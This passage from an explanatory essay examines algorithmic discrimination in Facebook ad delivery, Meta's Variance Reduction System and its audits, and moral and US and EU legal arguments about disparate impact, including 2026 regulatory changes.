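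To test this, Ali and colleagues ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 percent of the audience at very low budgets and less than 45 percent at high budgets. The researchers did not observe the price of each auction, but the pattern is what one would expect if women cost more to reach. A small landlord and a large one could therefore post the same ad to the same target audience and reach different people.

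An ad's content affected the gender makeup of its audience far more than its budget did. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75 percent men, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90 percent women. When the researchers removed the pictures and text, leaving only the link, the two audiences were 48 and 40 percent men. Restoring the text changed little, but restoring the picture brought back nearly all of the difference.

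These gaps were there from the start, before many people could have responded, so they probably did not arise because men clicked on the bodybuilding ad and the system learned to show it to more men. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although the click rates of men and women had not changed significantly.

The clearest evidence that Facebook's software skewed ad delivery by gender came from a test with images users could not see. The researchers made ten stereotypically masculine or feminine images 98 percent transparent, so that users saw a white square while the image data remained in the file. When they targeted all US adults, the audience was about 58 percent men for ads with masculine images and about 44 percent men for ads with feminine images. The invisible images affected delivery about as strongly as the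 visible ones. Users could not have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software must have classified them and predicted who would be interested.

The same thing happened with job ads. The researchers advertised eleven occupations, each with five pictures, to the same people at the same time with the same budget.

| Job advertised | Audience that saw the ads |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 72% white, 90% male |
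| Supermarket cashier | 85% female |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |
| Janitor | More than 75% Black, more than 65% female |

All eleven ads faced the same competitors, so rival bids cannot explain the differences between them. The housing ads varied less. An ad for a luxury rental reached an audience that was an estimated 27 percent white, while an ad for a cheap house for sale reached one that was an estimated 49 percent white. A neutral ad that linked to Google had an audience with about the same racial makeup as the luxury rental's. The list may have contained more active Black users than white ones, so the effect of content has to be judged by comparing the ads with each other rather than with an even split.

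These were test ads, and other ads for lumber jobs may reach different people. Ali and colleagues do not call every such gap wrong. They see little legal significance in who sees an ad for cosmetics, but US law restricts discrimination in ads for jobs and housing. A 2024 audit by Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann extended the concern to education, finding evidence of racial bias in how Facebook delivered universities' ads.

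### From targeting rules to a settlement

Facebook's first reforms limited how advertisers could choose their audiences. In 2016, ProPublica journalists bought housing ads that excluded people by "ethnic affinity." Under a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook stopped letting advertisers of housing, jobs and credit select people by age, gender or ZIP code. It also had a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. For housing, job and credit ads, it introduced a version that ignored those three traits, but outside auditors found that the resulting audiences were still demographically biased.

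Restrictions on targeting can give the delivery system more influence. An advertiser that is not allowed to select a narrow audience has to choose a broad one, and the auction then determines which small part of that audience sees the ad.

In June 2022, the US government alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits to decide who received housing ads, according to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*. A federal court approved a settlement six days after the government filed its complaint. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, and stopped letting housing advertisers use its tool for finding people similar to their existing customers. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

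In 2019, Ali and colleagues had suggested several remedies, including switching off optimization for some ads and showing them to a random sample of the target audience, or constraining the optimizer. The settlement adopted the second approach. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced that the VRS had started operating on US housing ads in January 2023, and later that the company had voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads.

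### The variance formula

"Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. It compares two sets of percentages for each ad. A group's delivered share is its share of the times the ad appeared on a screen, which advertisers call impressions. Its eligible share is based on everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting. It is the group's share of all the ad impressions those people received from any advertiser in the previous 30 days. Then

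variance = ½ · Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

where the sum runs over the groups. Meta calculates one figure for men and women and another for race, with four categories: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

Suppose a landlord's target audience contains 1,000 men who each saw 40 ads in the past month and 1,000 women who each saw 60. The eligible shares are therefore 40 percent for men and 60 percent for women. If men receive 55 percent of the impressions of the landlord's ad, the variance is ½ · (15 + 15), or 15 percent. Moving 15 of every 100 impressions from men to women would reduce it to zero.

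The Justice Department and Meta agreed in January 2023 on what share of housing ads had to stay within each limit.

| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the figures every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department approved it. The Justice Department's record lists five Guidehouse reports through the end of 2024. According to Austin, the first two found Meta in compliance. But *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Guidehouse works from data that Meta supplies. Guidehouse runs no test ads and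 receives no information about costs.

### How the system adjusts bids

Meta chose to withhold every individual's sex and race from the system that corrects ad delivery, so when an ad has reached too few women, the system cannot simply raise the ad's bid whenever the user is a woman. According to *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), the system receives a numerical summary of the user's past behavior and information on whether each group has so far received more or less of the ad than its share of the eligible audience. It uses these to decide whether to raise the ad's bid in that auction.

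It learns by trial and error in a simulation. After a fixed number of impressions, it receives the reward

reward = −Σ sign(v) · n

where v is a group's delivered share minus its eligible share at the start of the period, and n is the number of impressions the group has received since. If women had been underserved and the next 15 impressions go to 9 women and 6 men, the reward is 9 − 6 = 3.

The summary of a user's behavior thus substitutes for the user's sex and race. Meta concedes that these summaries are likely to be correlated with both, but says they also reflect many other things. Proxies of this kind help the ordinary auction split an audience, and here a second optimizer uses them to reverse the split.

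Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and ZIP codes rather than asking for it. To prevent anyone from working out one person's race, it counts impressions only in groups and adds random noise to the counts. Both measures make the correction less precise, particularly for small ads. In an illustration by Meta, the system updates its strategy after every 15 impressions, so it has 1,000 chances to improve for an ad with 15,000 impressions and 10 for an ad with 150.

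Showing an ad once can also narrow the racial gap in delivery while widening the gap by sex. Meta trained separate models for race and sex and combines their choices with a fixed rule. It does not expect to eliminate both gaps in every case.

The reward includes neither money nor the number of different people who see the ad, so showing a woman the ad for the tenth time yields the same reward as showing it to a woman who has never seen it.

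### What a passing score can hide

The settlement's formula counts impressions, so repeated views by one person count the same as views by different people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero. The researchers recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad, instead of impressions. Facebook already reports reach to advertisers, so the change would not require a new metric.

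The formula also compares shares rather than totals, which allows leveling down, or making groups equal by worsening the better-off group without helping the worse-off one. If 900 women and 600 men would have seen an ad, and the system reduces the number of women to 600, the variance can fall to zero even though no more men see the ad, so the worse-served group's coverage, the measure used for the ten-district city, would not improve.

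Leveling down can help a person who already saw an ad if, for example, ten people are competing for one apartment, because that person has a better chance when fewer others see it. It does not improve anyone's chances with a lender that will take every qualified applicant. In either case, the people who never saw the ad gain nothing.

A 10 percent limit gives small groups little protection. Suppose Black users make up 10 percent of the eligible audience. If an ad is never shown to them and white users receive those impressions instead, the race variance is ½ · (10 + 10), or 10 percent, so the ad meets the limit. The ad would exceed the 5 percent limit, but about two in five ads are allowed to do so. A company could also give all of the "other" category's impressions to one of the groups in it without changing the variance.

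An ad's audience can also be balanced on race and on sex separately without being balanced on the two together. If half of an ad's impressions go to Black men and half to white women, both variances can be zero even though no Black woman has seen the ad. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer from the nonprofit Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) criticizes the VRS for missing such combinations and for leaving out other protected traits, such as disability.

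Ebadolahi also wants the goal to be independent of past ad delivery, but the eligible share depends on it. In the landlord's case, there were as many men as women, yet the target for men was 40 percent because they had seen fewer ads. This rule has a practical basis, since a platform can't show an ad to people who rarely log in. But if men saw fewer ads because advertisers had bid less for them, the eligible share would carry that difference into the new ad.

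Finally, the targets count ads, not the people who see them. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet the targets by correcting small campaigns and not the largest ones. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues sampled about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The settlement allows 19 percent of the larger housing ads to exceed the 10 percent limit on race. If the exempt ads in the sample were the largest 19 percent, they would account for 79 percent of all impressions, compared with 19 percent if Meta exempted ads at random.

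This calculation measures a loophole, but there is no evidence that Meta has used it. The Justice Department announced that the VRS would operate on all housing ads. Meta's description of the VRS suggests that failures would tend to occur among small ads, because they give the system few chances to adjust. A reviewer could settle this by comparing the sizes of the ads that meet the limits with those of the ads that don't.

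### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical ads and labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches on the VRS. Running real housing ads without the label would have broken Facebook's rules, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and targeted a balanced list of 30,000 North Carolina voters. They compared delivery for 36 pairs, half by race and half by sex.

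The VRS did what the settlement required. The race variance was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs without the VRS, but with it the variance was below 10 percent in every pair and below 5 percent in 15. The sex variance was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 pairs, and it fell further in some.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with the VRS. This makes those ads look close to the target almost by definition, but match rates offer an independent check. Facebook matched white voters and women on the lists to accounts at higher rates than Black voters and men, and the resulting mix (43 percent Black and 45 percent male) was nearly the same as the estimate (42 and 45 percent).

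With the VRS on, the ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0 percent more. Advertisers paid the difference without being told, because Meta does not report how the VRS changes their bids.

Without the VRS, the ad for the hair product went disproportionately to Black women. The researchers ran six pairs of the ad and found that in four, turning the VRS on reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups they compared. In a fifth, one group lost a substantial number of viewers without a matching gain in the other. This is an example of leveling down, though for a single product and with small budgets.

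The label may do more than switch on the VRS. Meta says that it also removes inputs that could identify protected traits from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads. With fewer inputs, a model may predict less accurately who will click, and that alone could raise costs. The two ads in each pair also went to different lists, so that they would not bid against each other, and may have faced different competitors. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens to an ad with the housing label than of how much of the extra cost comes from the VRS.

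The lower variance, however, probably comes from the VRS. The researchers also ran the hair product ad with the job and credit labels, which restrict inputs in the same way as the housing label. With the housing label, 43 to 44 percent of the audience was Black. With the job or credit label it was 55 to 60 percent, not far below the 60 to 65 percent without a label. Meta said it was using the VRS for all three categories, but only housing ads had binding targets.

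The reward explains much of this pattern. Meta trained the system to move impressions toward groups that had received too few, and it did. The reward did not discourage spending more of the advertiser's budget on each person or reaching fewer people. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, quantities that an objective omits fall when they compete with those it includes. The VRS shows that this can happen even when the objective is designed for fairness rather than profit. Low variance was meant to indicate better access to housing, but the system can lower the variance without improving anyone's access.

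### Splitting the budget

Showing an ad to equal numbers of men and women may unavoidably cost more per person. Suppose that reaching a man costs 1 cent and reaching a woman costs 2 cents. A budget of $20 buys an audience of 2,000 men, or about 667 men and 667 women. At these prices, the equal audience is a third smaller regardless of how the platform bids.

To test whether the VRS's drawbacks were unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split the $20 budget into four separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under the VRS, again in 36 experiments. In the vast majority, the split campaigns reached more Black users, white users, women and men, and cost less per person reached.

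The researchers do not explain why. One plausible reason is that a campaign for Black women can go to those who are cheapest to reach, while the VRS has to raise its bids using only estimates of who belongs to which group. Whatever the reason, the comparison shows that at least part of the extra cost came from Meta's design rather than from reaching a more balanced audience.

Splitting a budget equally does not guarantee an equal audience. In the example where reaching a man costs 1 cent and reaching a woman costs 2, two budgets of $10 would reach 1,000 men and 500 women. That is more people in total, but fewer women, than the same $20 would reach with an equal audience. The method would also become unwieldy with many groups, since two sexes, four racial categories and five age bands would require 40 campaigns.

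Advertisers can't easily split their budgets this way themselves. Most do not know the race of the people they want to reach, and Meta forbids targeting housing ads by gender. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta split budgets on advertisers' behalf, using the same estimates of race as the VRS. But Meta would then have to choose who sees an ad based on sex and estimated race. The seller with equal prices and the lender with a corrected risk model faced the same difficulty. Meta's design avoids using those traits for individuals, which may partly explain the lower reach.

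### Meta's case and the question of interest

Meta presented the VRS as a first step on a problem where experts had not agreed on what fairness means. It acknowledged in advance that the system would reduce variance imperfectly and that seeing an ad is different from getting the opportunity it advertises. For example, a person may see an apartment online and rent it through a broker without Meta knowing.

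Meta's strongest reservation is that the baseline, the eligible share, takes no account of whether people want to see an ad. If one group is much less interested in a type of job, Meta asks whether the platform should still show the ad evenly, even if it displaces an ad for a job that the group would prefer. Timmaraju and colleagues explain that the answer depends on what targeting means. Even delivery gives qualified people equal chances if the advertiser's target audience is a list of people qualified to see the ad, but it ignores a real difference in interest between groups if the audience is only a rough guess at who might be interested.

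The objection has some force for jobs, but the experiments with invisible pictures weaken it. Facebook's software predicted that a white square would interest men before any man had responded to it. Such predictions can be wrong, and someone wrongly predicted to have no interest in lumber work has no way to find out or object. Meta notes that lasting injustice can shape what people appear to prefer, so even an accurate prediction might repeat an old exclusion. For housing, Meta adopted the rule it had agreed with the government, which requires the VRS to reduce the variance whatever its cause.

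Another way to deal with differences in interest could be to ask people what they want to see. Meta suggests that stated preferences might deserve more weight than predicted ones. Imana and colleagues propose letting users turn off relevance predictions only for housing, job and credit ads. Someone who wanted to see ads for lumber jobs would then be at least as likely to see them as other people in the advertiser's audience, apart from the effects of price.

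Meta also warns that advertisers may move to platforms without such safeguards. They would have a reason to move if prices per person were higher, so a cheaper method would benefit both Meta and its users.

### After June 27, 2026

The settlement provided for court oversight until June 27, 2026. A brief search found no announcement that the court had extended it, no later report by Guidehouse, and no statement from Meta about whether the VRS still runs on housing ads.

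The labeling rules appear to still be in place. Meta's *Ads and Commerce* says that since January 2025, US advertisers have had to label ads for financial products and services, a category that replaced credit and carries the same audience restrictions as housing and jobs. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the June 28 and August 1, 2026 versions of a Meta page about these categories and found no sentences added or removed. But advertisers can follow the same labeling rules whether the VRS corrects the audience strongly, weakly or not at all.

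The job and credit ads offer the best available hint of what the system does without binding targets. In those tests, the label was in place and Meta said the VRS was running, but the variance stayed above the 10 percent that the settlement allowed for housing. Anyone with a few hundred dollars could now run a smaller version of the comparison for housing ads. Repeating all 36 original pairs would cost $1,440 at $20 an ad.

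## When an unequal effect counts as discrimination

The US government could make Meta narrow the gaps in who sees its housing ads because the Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing. Few laws apply as directly to delivery maps or retail prices. People may still have good reason to object to gaps that no law covers, and a company can break the law without meaning harm. Whether an unequal effect is wrong is therefore a separate question from whether it is illegal, although some of the same arguments apply to both.

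### A moral argument and its premises

Someone who believes that Amazon wronged the people of Roxbury in 2016 could argue from four premises:

1. The gap is real, and the people on the wrong side of it missed something worth having.
2. The gap extends an earlier injustice.
3. The company could have foreseen it.
4. The company could have avoided most of it cheaply.

The argument also needs the principle that nobody should knowingly or carelessly extend an injustice if avoiding it would require little sacrifice. Most of the philosophical disagreement is about this principle, but the argument's other premises do not hold in some of the documented cases.

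The first premise is well established for Amazon's map but unproven for most surveillance pricing, because nobody seems to have measured recently what different groups pay. Whether it holds also depends on the measure used. In the loan audit by Coots and colleagues, Black borrowers appear to get a worse deal than white borrowers if judged by interest rates, but a better one if judged by the lender's profits.

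The second premise is the hardest to establish. Redlining helped to segregate American cities, so a map that follows the density of Prime members probably follows some of redlining's effects too. But nobody has traced how a refused mortgage in 1940 led to a missing Prime membership in 2016, and some of the excluded areas were no poorer than the ones Amazon served. Other gaps don't obviously result from an injustice. Women on the lending platform probably overpaid because its risk estimates were slightly off. If that was wrong, it was for the simpler reason that they paid more than their own risk justified.

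Amazon could have foreseen the gap by comparing its own list of ZIP codes with the public census data that Bloomberg's journalists used. A company that could not have known about a gap is hard to blame for the launch, though it may owe people a remedy once it finds out.

The fourth premise limits the argument to near-ties. In the ten-district city, replacing the fifth district with the sixth loses 4 orders out of 1,100. If the forecast for the sixth were 150 orders instead of 196, the same swap would lose 50 orders, or 4.5 percent. The people in the sixth district would have just as strong a claim on fast delivery, but the argument would no longer clearly apply. It leaves open how much a firm must give up when a fairer result would cost it a substantial amount. Amazon's quick reversal in Boston shows that the company could afford to serve Roxbury, but it doesn't show that doing so was cheap.

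The swap would also mean that the 1,000 people in the fifth district miss out. Choosing the sixth district because fewer people there own cars is a reason unrelated to race, but if the people in the fifth were passed over because most of them are white, they have a complaint of their own.

### The defense from accurate prediction

Economists have a standard account of how unequal treatment can arise without prejudice, which they call statistical discrimination. Edmund Phelps set out one version in 1972. An employer wants to know an applicant's ability but sees only an imperfect test score and the applicant's group. The employer's best estimate is

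estimate = γ · score + (1 − γ) · group average

where γ is the reliability of the test, from 0 to 1. (It equals the variance of ability divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's errors.) Suppose γ is 0.6 and two applicants both score 110. If one comes from a group that averages 100 and the other from a group that averages 90, the employer should expect 106 from the first and 102 from the second, and will offer the second less for the same score.

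Even if the averages are equal, the estimates can differ between groups, because a less reliable test hurts a group's strongest applicants and helps its weakest. If both groups average 100 but the test is less reliable for the second, with γ at 0.3, a member of the second group who scores 110 gets an estimate of 103 instead of 106, and one who scores 90 gets 97 instead of 94.

Kenneth Arrow added in 1973 that employers can make such beliefs true by acting on them. Suppose training costs a worker $5,000 and a skilled job pays $20,000 more than an unskilled one. If trained workers have a 50 percent chance of getting a skilled job, training raises expected pay by $10,000, which is more than it costs. If employers doubt one group and give its trained members only a 20 percent chance, training raises expected pay by $4,000, so members of that group don't train. Employers then find few trained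 workers in that group, so their doubts become accurate, even though the two groups started out equally able.

This gives a company a respectable defense. It has no ill will toward anyone, its predictions are right on average, and a competitor that ignored the same information would lose money. Delivery software looks even more innocent because, unlike the employer in Phelps's model, who uses the applicant's group, it has no data on race.

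However, accuracy is not a complete excuse under American law. A lender may not use a borrower's sex to set prices, even when that would make them more accurate. A defender of the delivery software can answer that the lender's offense would be sorting people by a protected trait, whatever the result. That distinction is reasonable, but the defense then depends on the software not classifying people by race, and the accuracy of its forecasts adds little.

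Arrow's model also weakens the claim that employers merely respond to facts, because in it employers together create the shortage of trained workers that each of them observes. No single employer could end the shortage by changing its own policy, so the model supports a rule that binds all employers more than it supports blaming any one of them.

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), a much-cited article on hiring software, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that a model can learn bias from the people who labeled its examples. If past managers underrated women, a model that reproduces their ratings perfectly will underrate women too. The health score that predicted cost had a related fault. Barocas and Selbst considered the problem harder when a model's data accurately describes an unequal world, because there is no error to fix. They expected US employment law to permit many such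 models, since an employer can usually defend a practice by showing that it predicts job performance.

### Whether companies must repair history

Amazon did not segregate Boston. On one view, repairing the damage is a job for the public, which can pay for it through taxes. If companies have to do it, the cost lands on them by accident: a firm in a segregated city pays and a firm in a mixed one does not, even if both behave in the same way. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has made a legal point that supports this view. In an August notice about its civil rights rules, HUD (2026) argued that the Constitution permits a government to remedy its own past discrimination but does not oblige it to. If even the city that did the damage has no constitutional duty to repair it, a retailer that arrived decades later would seem to have less of one. (The Constitution sets a minimum,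 though, and neither morality nor legislation has to stop there.)

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, replies that repairing an injustice is different from compounding it. She has long used the example of an insurer that charges more to women whose partners beat them. The insurer did not commit the abuse, and its estimate of the risk is correct. But it compounds the injustice by treating the effects of the abuse as a reason to charge the victims more. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018) argues that everyone has a reason not to compound an injustice, even one they had no part in, but that this reason can be outweighed.

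*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) introduced disparate impact into American law. Duke Power, an electricity company, openly discriminated against Black workers until the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. It then required a high school diploma and a minimum score on an intelligence test for some jobs, although neither had much to do with the work. Fewer Black applicants met the requirements because segregated schools had given them a worse education. The Supreme Court ruled that the Act also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation." Duke Power's record of open discrimination made it easier to challenge than a company with no such history.

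Hellman's principle applies less clearly to Amazon's map. The launch took nothing away from Roxbury, so whether it compounded an injustice depends on the baseline, as with impact penalties. The principle also covers a great deal of ordinary business. A lender who considers savings and a landlord who asks about income both take account of something that past injustice has shaped.

The principle is manageable only because other reasons can outweigh it, so the cost of the alternative is again decisive. The objection about history is strong against a rule that would make a firm serve unprofitable districts indefinitely. It is much weaker against giving up 4 orders in 1,100, a loss too small to count as paying for a city's segregation.

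### Equal treatment or equal outcomes

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." The order, as quoted in a January proposal by HUD (2026), describes equal treatment as a guarantee of "equality of opportunity, not outcomes," and says that liability for outcomes creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" wherever results differ.

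The worry about a presumption of illegality has some basis. In *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, Gail Heriot argues that it is hard to think of any real job qualification that does not have a disparate impact on some group. Similarly, none of the 252 possible maps for the ten-district city gives Black and white residents equal coverage. The smallest gap is 18 percentage points, so if a gap alone were enough to break the law, the firm could not lawfully launch.

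But an unequal effect alone has never been enough to make a practice unlawful. Under the HUD regulation that the January proposal would remove, a practice with a discriminatory effect is still lawful if the defendant has a sufficient justification. The Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, but it also set out safeguards against abusive claims. "Near insurmountable" therefore overstates the difficulty of the written test. The expense is real, though, because, as HUD pointed out in August, an organization may not know that its results differ by race until it pays for an analysis.

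The order's supporters have a better argument, which concerns what companies do to avoid being sued. HUD argued that liability for effects pushes organizations to treat racial groups differently to even out the results, which equal treatment forbids. The Mortgage Bankers Association similarly told a federal court that New Jersey's rule on disparate impact drives lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

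Correcting an unequal effect sometimes requires a company to consider race when deciding about individuals. The lender in the audit and the seller in Strack and Yang's model both faced that kind of choice. But giving the health score a better target nearly doubled the Black share of the top-ranked patients, and the researchers used race only to compare the models' results. A company can compare two delivery maps in the same way. HUD's argument is a persuasive objection to deciding about individuals by race, but a much weaker one to checking a policy's effects before adopting it.

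A firm that picks the sixth district to narrow the racial gap falls somewhere between the two, because its rule may be neutral but it chose the rule for its effect on race. In a related case, described in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026), parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, accuse the school district of designing a race-neutral admissions policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. A court first dismissed the suit because Asian American students' share of the places was no smaller than their share of the applicants. On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a group in this position must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The case concerns public schools, so a ruling would not directly govern a retailer. But if the parents win, companies may become more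 nervous about choosing any neutral policy for its effect on a racial gap.

### The American test in three steps

The courts' usual method for judging disparate impact has three steps. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) describes them for housing cases. (The law firm's title runs ahead of events, since HUD had only proposed to rescind them.)

1. The plaintiff shows that a policy has a discriminatory effect.
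2. The defendant shows that the policy is necessary to some nondiscriminatory purpose.
3. In many courts, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same or similar goals.

Suppose a law applied this test to the ten-district city. The plaintiffs would first show that the service covers 14.7 percent of Black residents and 68.2 percent of white residents. The firm would answer that it has vans for only five districts and chose those with the most expected orders. The plaintiffs would then propose replacing the fifth district with the sixth.

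The result could depend on whether an alternative must achieve the "same" goal or only a "similar" one. If the goal is to get as many orders as possible, a map with 1,096 expected orders does not achieve the same goal as one with 1,100, but almost anyone would call it similar. The plaintiffs would also need to know the forecasts. Without them, outsiders can see a gap but can't easily show that an alternative would lose few orders.

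The second step catches some kinds of gap better than others. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act, defends disparate-impact law for AI hiring tools in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. The health score would fail an equivalent test, because hospitals needed to find sick patients and it identified those whose care was expensive. Correct forecasts of orders and correct estimates of delivery costs would pass. If the data is accurate and the gap comes from correlation or cost, plaintiffs have their best chance at the third step.

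### A bookstore and its Roma customers

European Union law has its own version of the test. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor at Radboud University, applies it to a commercial algorithm in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, first published in 2020. His example is an online bookstore that varies its prices by the customer's location to increase its profit. The store has no interest in ethnicity, and the price differences are not due to postage or taxes, but people on streets where most residents are Roma pay 20 percent more on average.

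The EU's Racial Equality Directive covers this store because it applies to goods and services available to the public. The store did not commit direct discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate treatment, because it did not set its prices for reasons related to ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination has three elements: an apparently neutral practice, a particular disadvantage for people of one ethnic origin, and the absence of an objective justification. The first two are easy to establish here, because pricing by location appears neutral and paying more is a disadvantage. The EU's Court of Justice has said that the disadvantage does not need to be especially serious.

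CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity supplier, mounted its meters 6 m above the ground in districts where many Roma lived and at 1.7 m elsewhere. It said it wanted to prevent tampering. Ms. Nikolova, who lived in a district with the higher meters, complained that she could not read hers. She was not Roma, but the court held in 2015 that the directive protected her too. By the same reasoning, a white resident could complain about a delivery map that excludes their district.

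European law also helps claimants with proof. Once a customer presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove there was none, and a lack of bad intentions is no defense. But someone who sees a price of €12 doesn't know that people across town see €10, let alone that the difference follows ethnic lines. Zuiderveen Borgesius expects customers to have trouble obtaining the statistics they would need to show this.

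### Whether profit can justify a gap

The bookstore would have to show that it had a legitimate aim and that its prices were an appropriate and necessary way to pursue it. Its aim was to increase profit, and the law is unsettled on whether that aim is legitimate. Seeking profit is lawful, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. In the *Achbita* case of 2017, the Court of Justice relied on that freedom when it accepted that an employer's wish to appear neutral to customers was a legitimate reason to ban visible religious signs, including headscarves. Scholars criticized the judgment as too friendly to business.

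On the other side, Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that the court had never expressly accepted higher profit as a legitimate aim. The aims it has accepted, such as preventing fraud or protecting health, are more specific. It has also ruled that governments cannot justify discrimination by budget concerns alone, and one could argue that companies should not be able to either. Coots and colleagues note that in lending, American courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification.

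Even if a court accepts profit as an aim, what counts as necessary can depend on how that aim is described. If the firm in the ten-district city aims for the most orders possible, only one map achieves that, and every alternative fails by definition. Many maps would meet the broader aim of running a profitable service, so the firm could not call the most unequal one necessary. A court that accepts "as much profit as possible" as the aim has in effect accepted any profitable practice, and the test would then rule out only discrimination that does not increase profit. The same argument would have excused much open discrimination by businesses whose white customers preferred it.

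Necessity can be hard to judge even when the aim is modest. The bookstore would struggle to argue that its prices are necessary if its competitors did well without them. Another pricing scheme might earn the same profit and burden Roma less. But to look for one, the bookstore would need to know where Roma live, and EU law strictly limits collecting data on ethnicity.

The last part of the European test is to weigh the harm against the benefit. Suppose a book costs the store €6. In a mostly Roma area, it sells 100 copies at €12, for a profit of €600. At €10 it would sell 130 copies, for a profit of €520. The higher price earns the store €80 more, but the 100 buyers pay €200 more in total and another 30 people go without the book. This looks disproportionate, but raising any price above cost takes more from customers than it gives the seller, so a judge who only compared the two sums would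 have to condemn every such increase.

The judge needs other considerations, and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests several. A price difference of hundreds of euros is worse than one of a few euros. Unequal prices for staple foods are worse than unequal prices for luxuries, and a monopolist has less excuse than a shop with rivals. These considerations seem right for the moral question too. They imply that profit can justify a small gap in something people can easily do without or buy elsewhere, but that a company needs a better reason for a large gap in food, housing, credit or medical care.

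### American law in December 2026

American law on disparate impact changed more between late 2025 and the end of 2026 than it had in decades. The table shows where the main federal statutes stood in early December 2026.

| Area | Statute | Claims based on effects alone |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, including mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Available under the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Rejected by a federal rule that two lawsuits are challenging |
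| Employment | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Written into the statute in 1991, but under attack from the Justice Department |
| Programs with federal funding | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Closed to private plaintiffs since 2001, and several agencies have now dropped their own rules |

The largest change for commercial algorithms was in credit. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, reversing a position that regulators had held since 1977. The rule took effect on July 21, and no court appears to have blocked it. The rule still forbids neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected trait, but only if the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. The bureau therefore no longer considers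 it a violation when a proxy arises from correlation, as most proxies in commercial systems do.

A group of nonprofits and consultancies sued in Washington on May 27. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the credit statute's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a trait includes effects, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded the statute in 1976. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the statute to intentional discrimination. This history favors the plaintiffs, but the statute's wording helps them less. In 2015 the Supreme Court relied partly on the Fair Housing Act's phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, and the credit statute has no such phrase. The Court has also read similar language in Title VI, "on the ground of," as covering only intentional discrimination.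 But the judges will not have to defer to the bureau, because since a 2024 ruling, as HUD itself emphasized in January, courts decide for themselves what a statute means.

The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed a second suit against the same rule in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They also object to two other changes in the rule. One narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which had prevented lenders from avoiding Black neighborhoods when they placed branches or advertised. The other restricts special purpose credit programs, which lend to groups that have had trouble getting credit. The rule therefore gives lenders less reason to look for unintended gaps and fewer ways to close them. Two of the plaintiffs in the first suit sell fairness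 testing to lenders and say that they have already lost work. They have an interest in the case, but their claim is plausible because few companies pay to find a problem that regulators will ignore.

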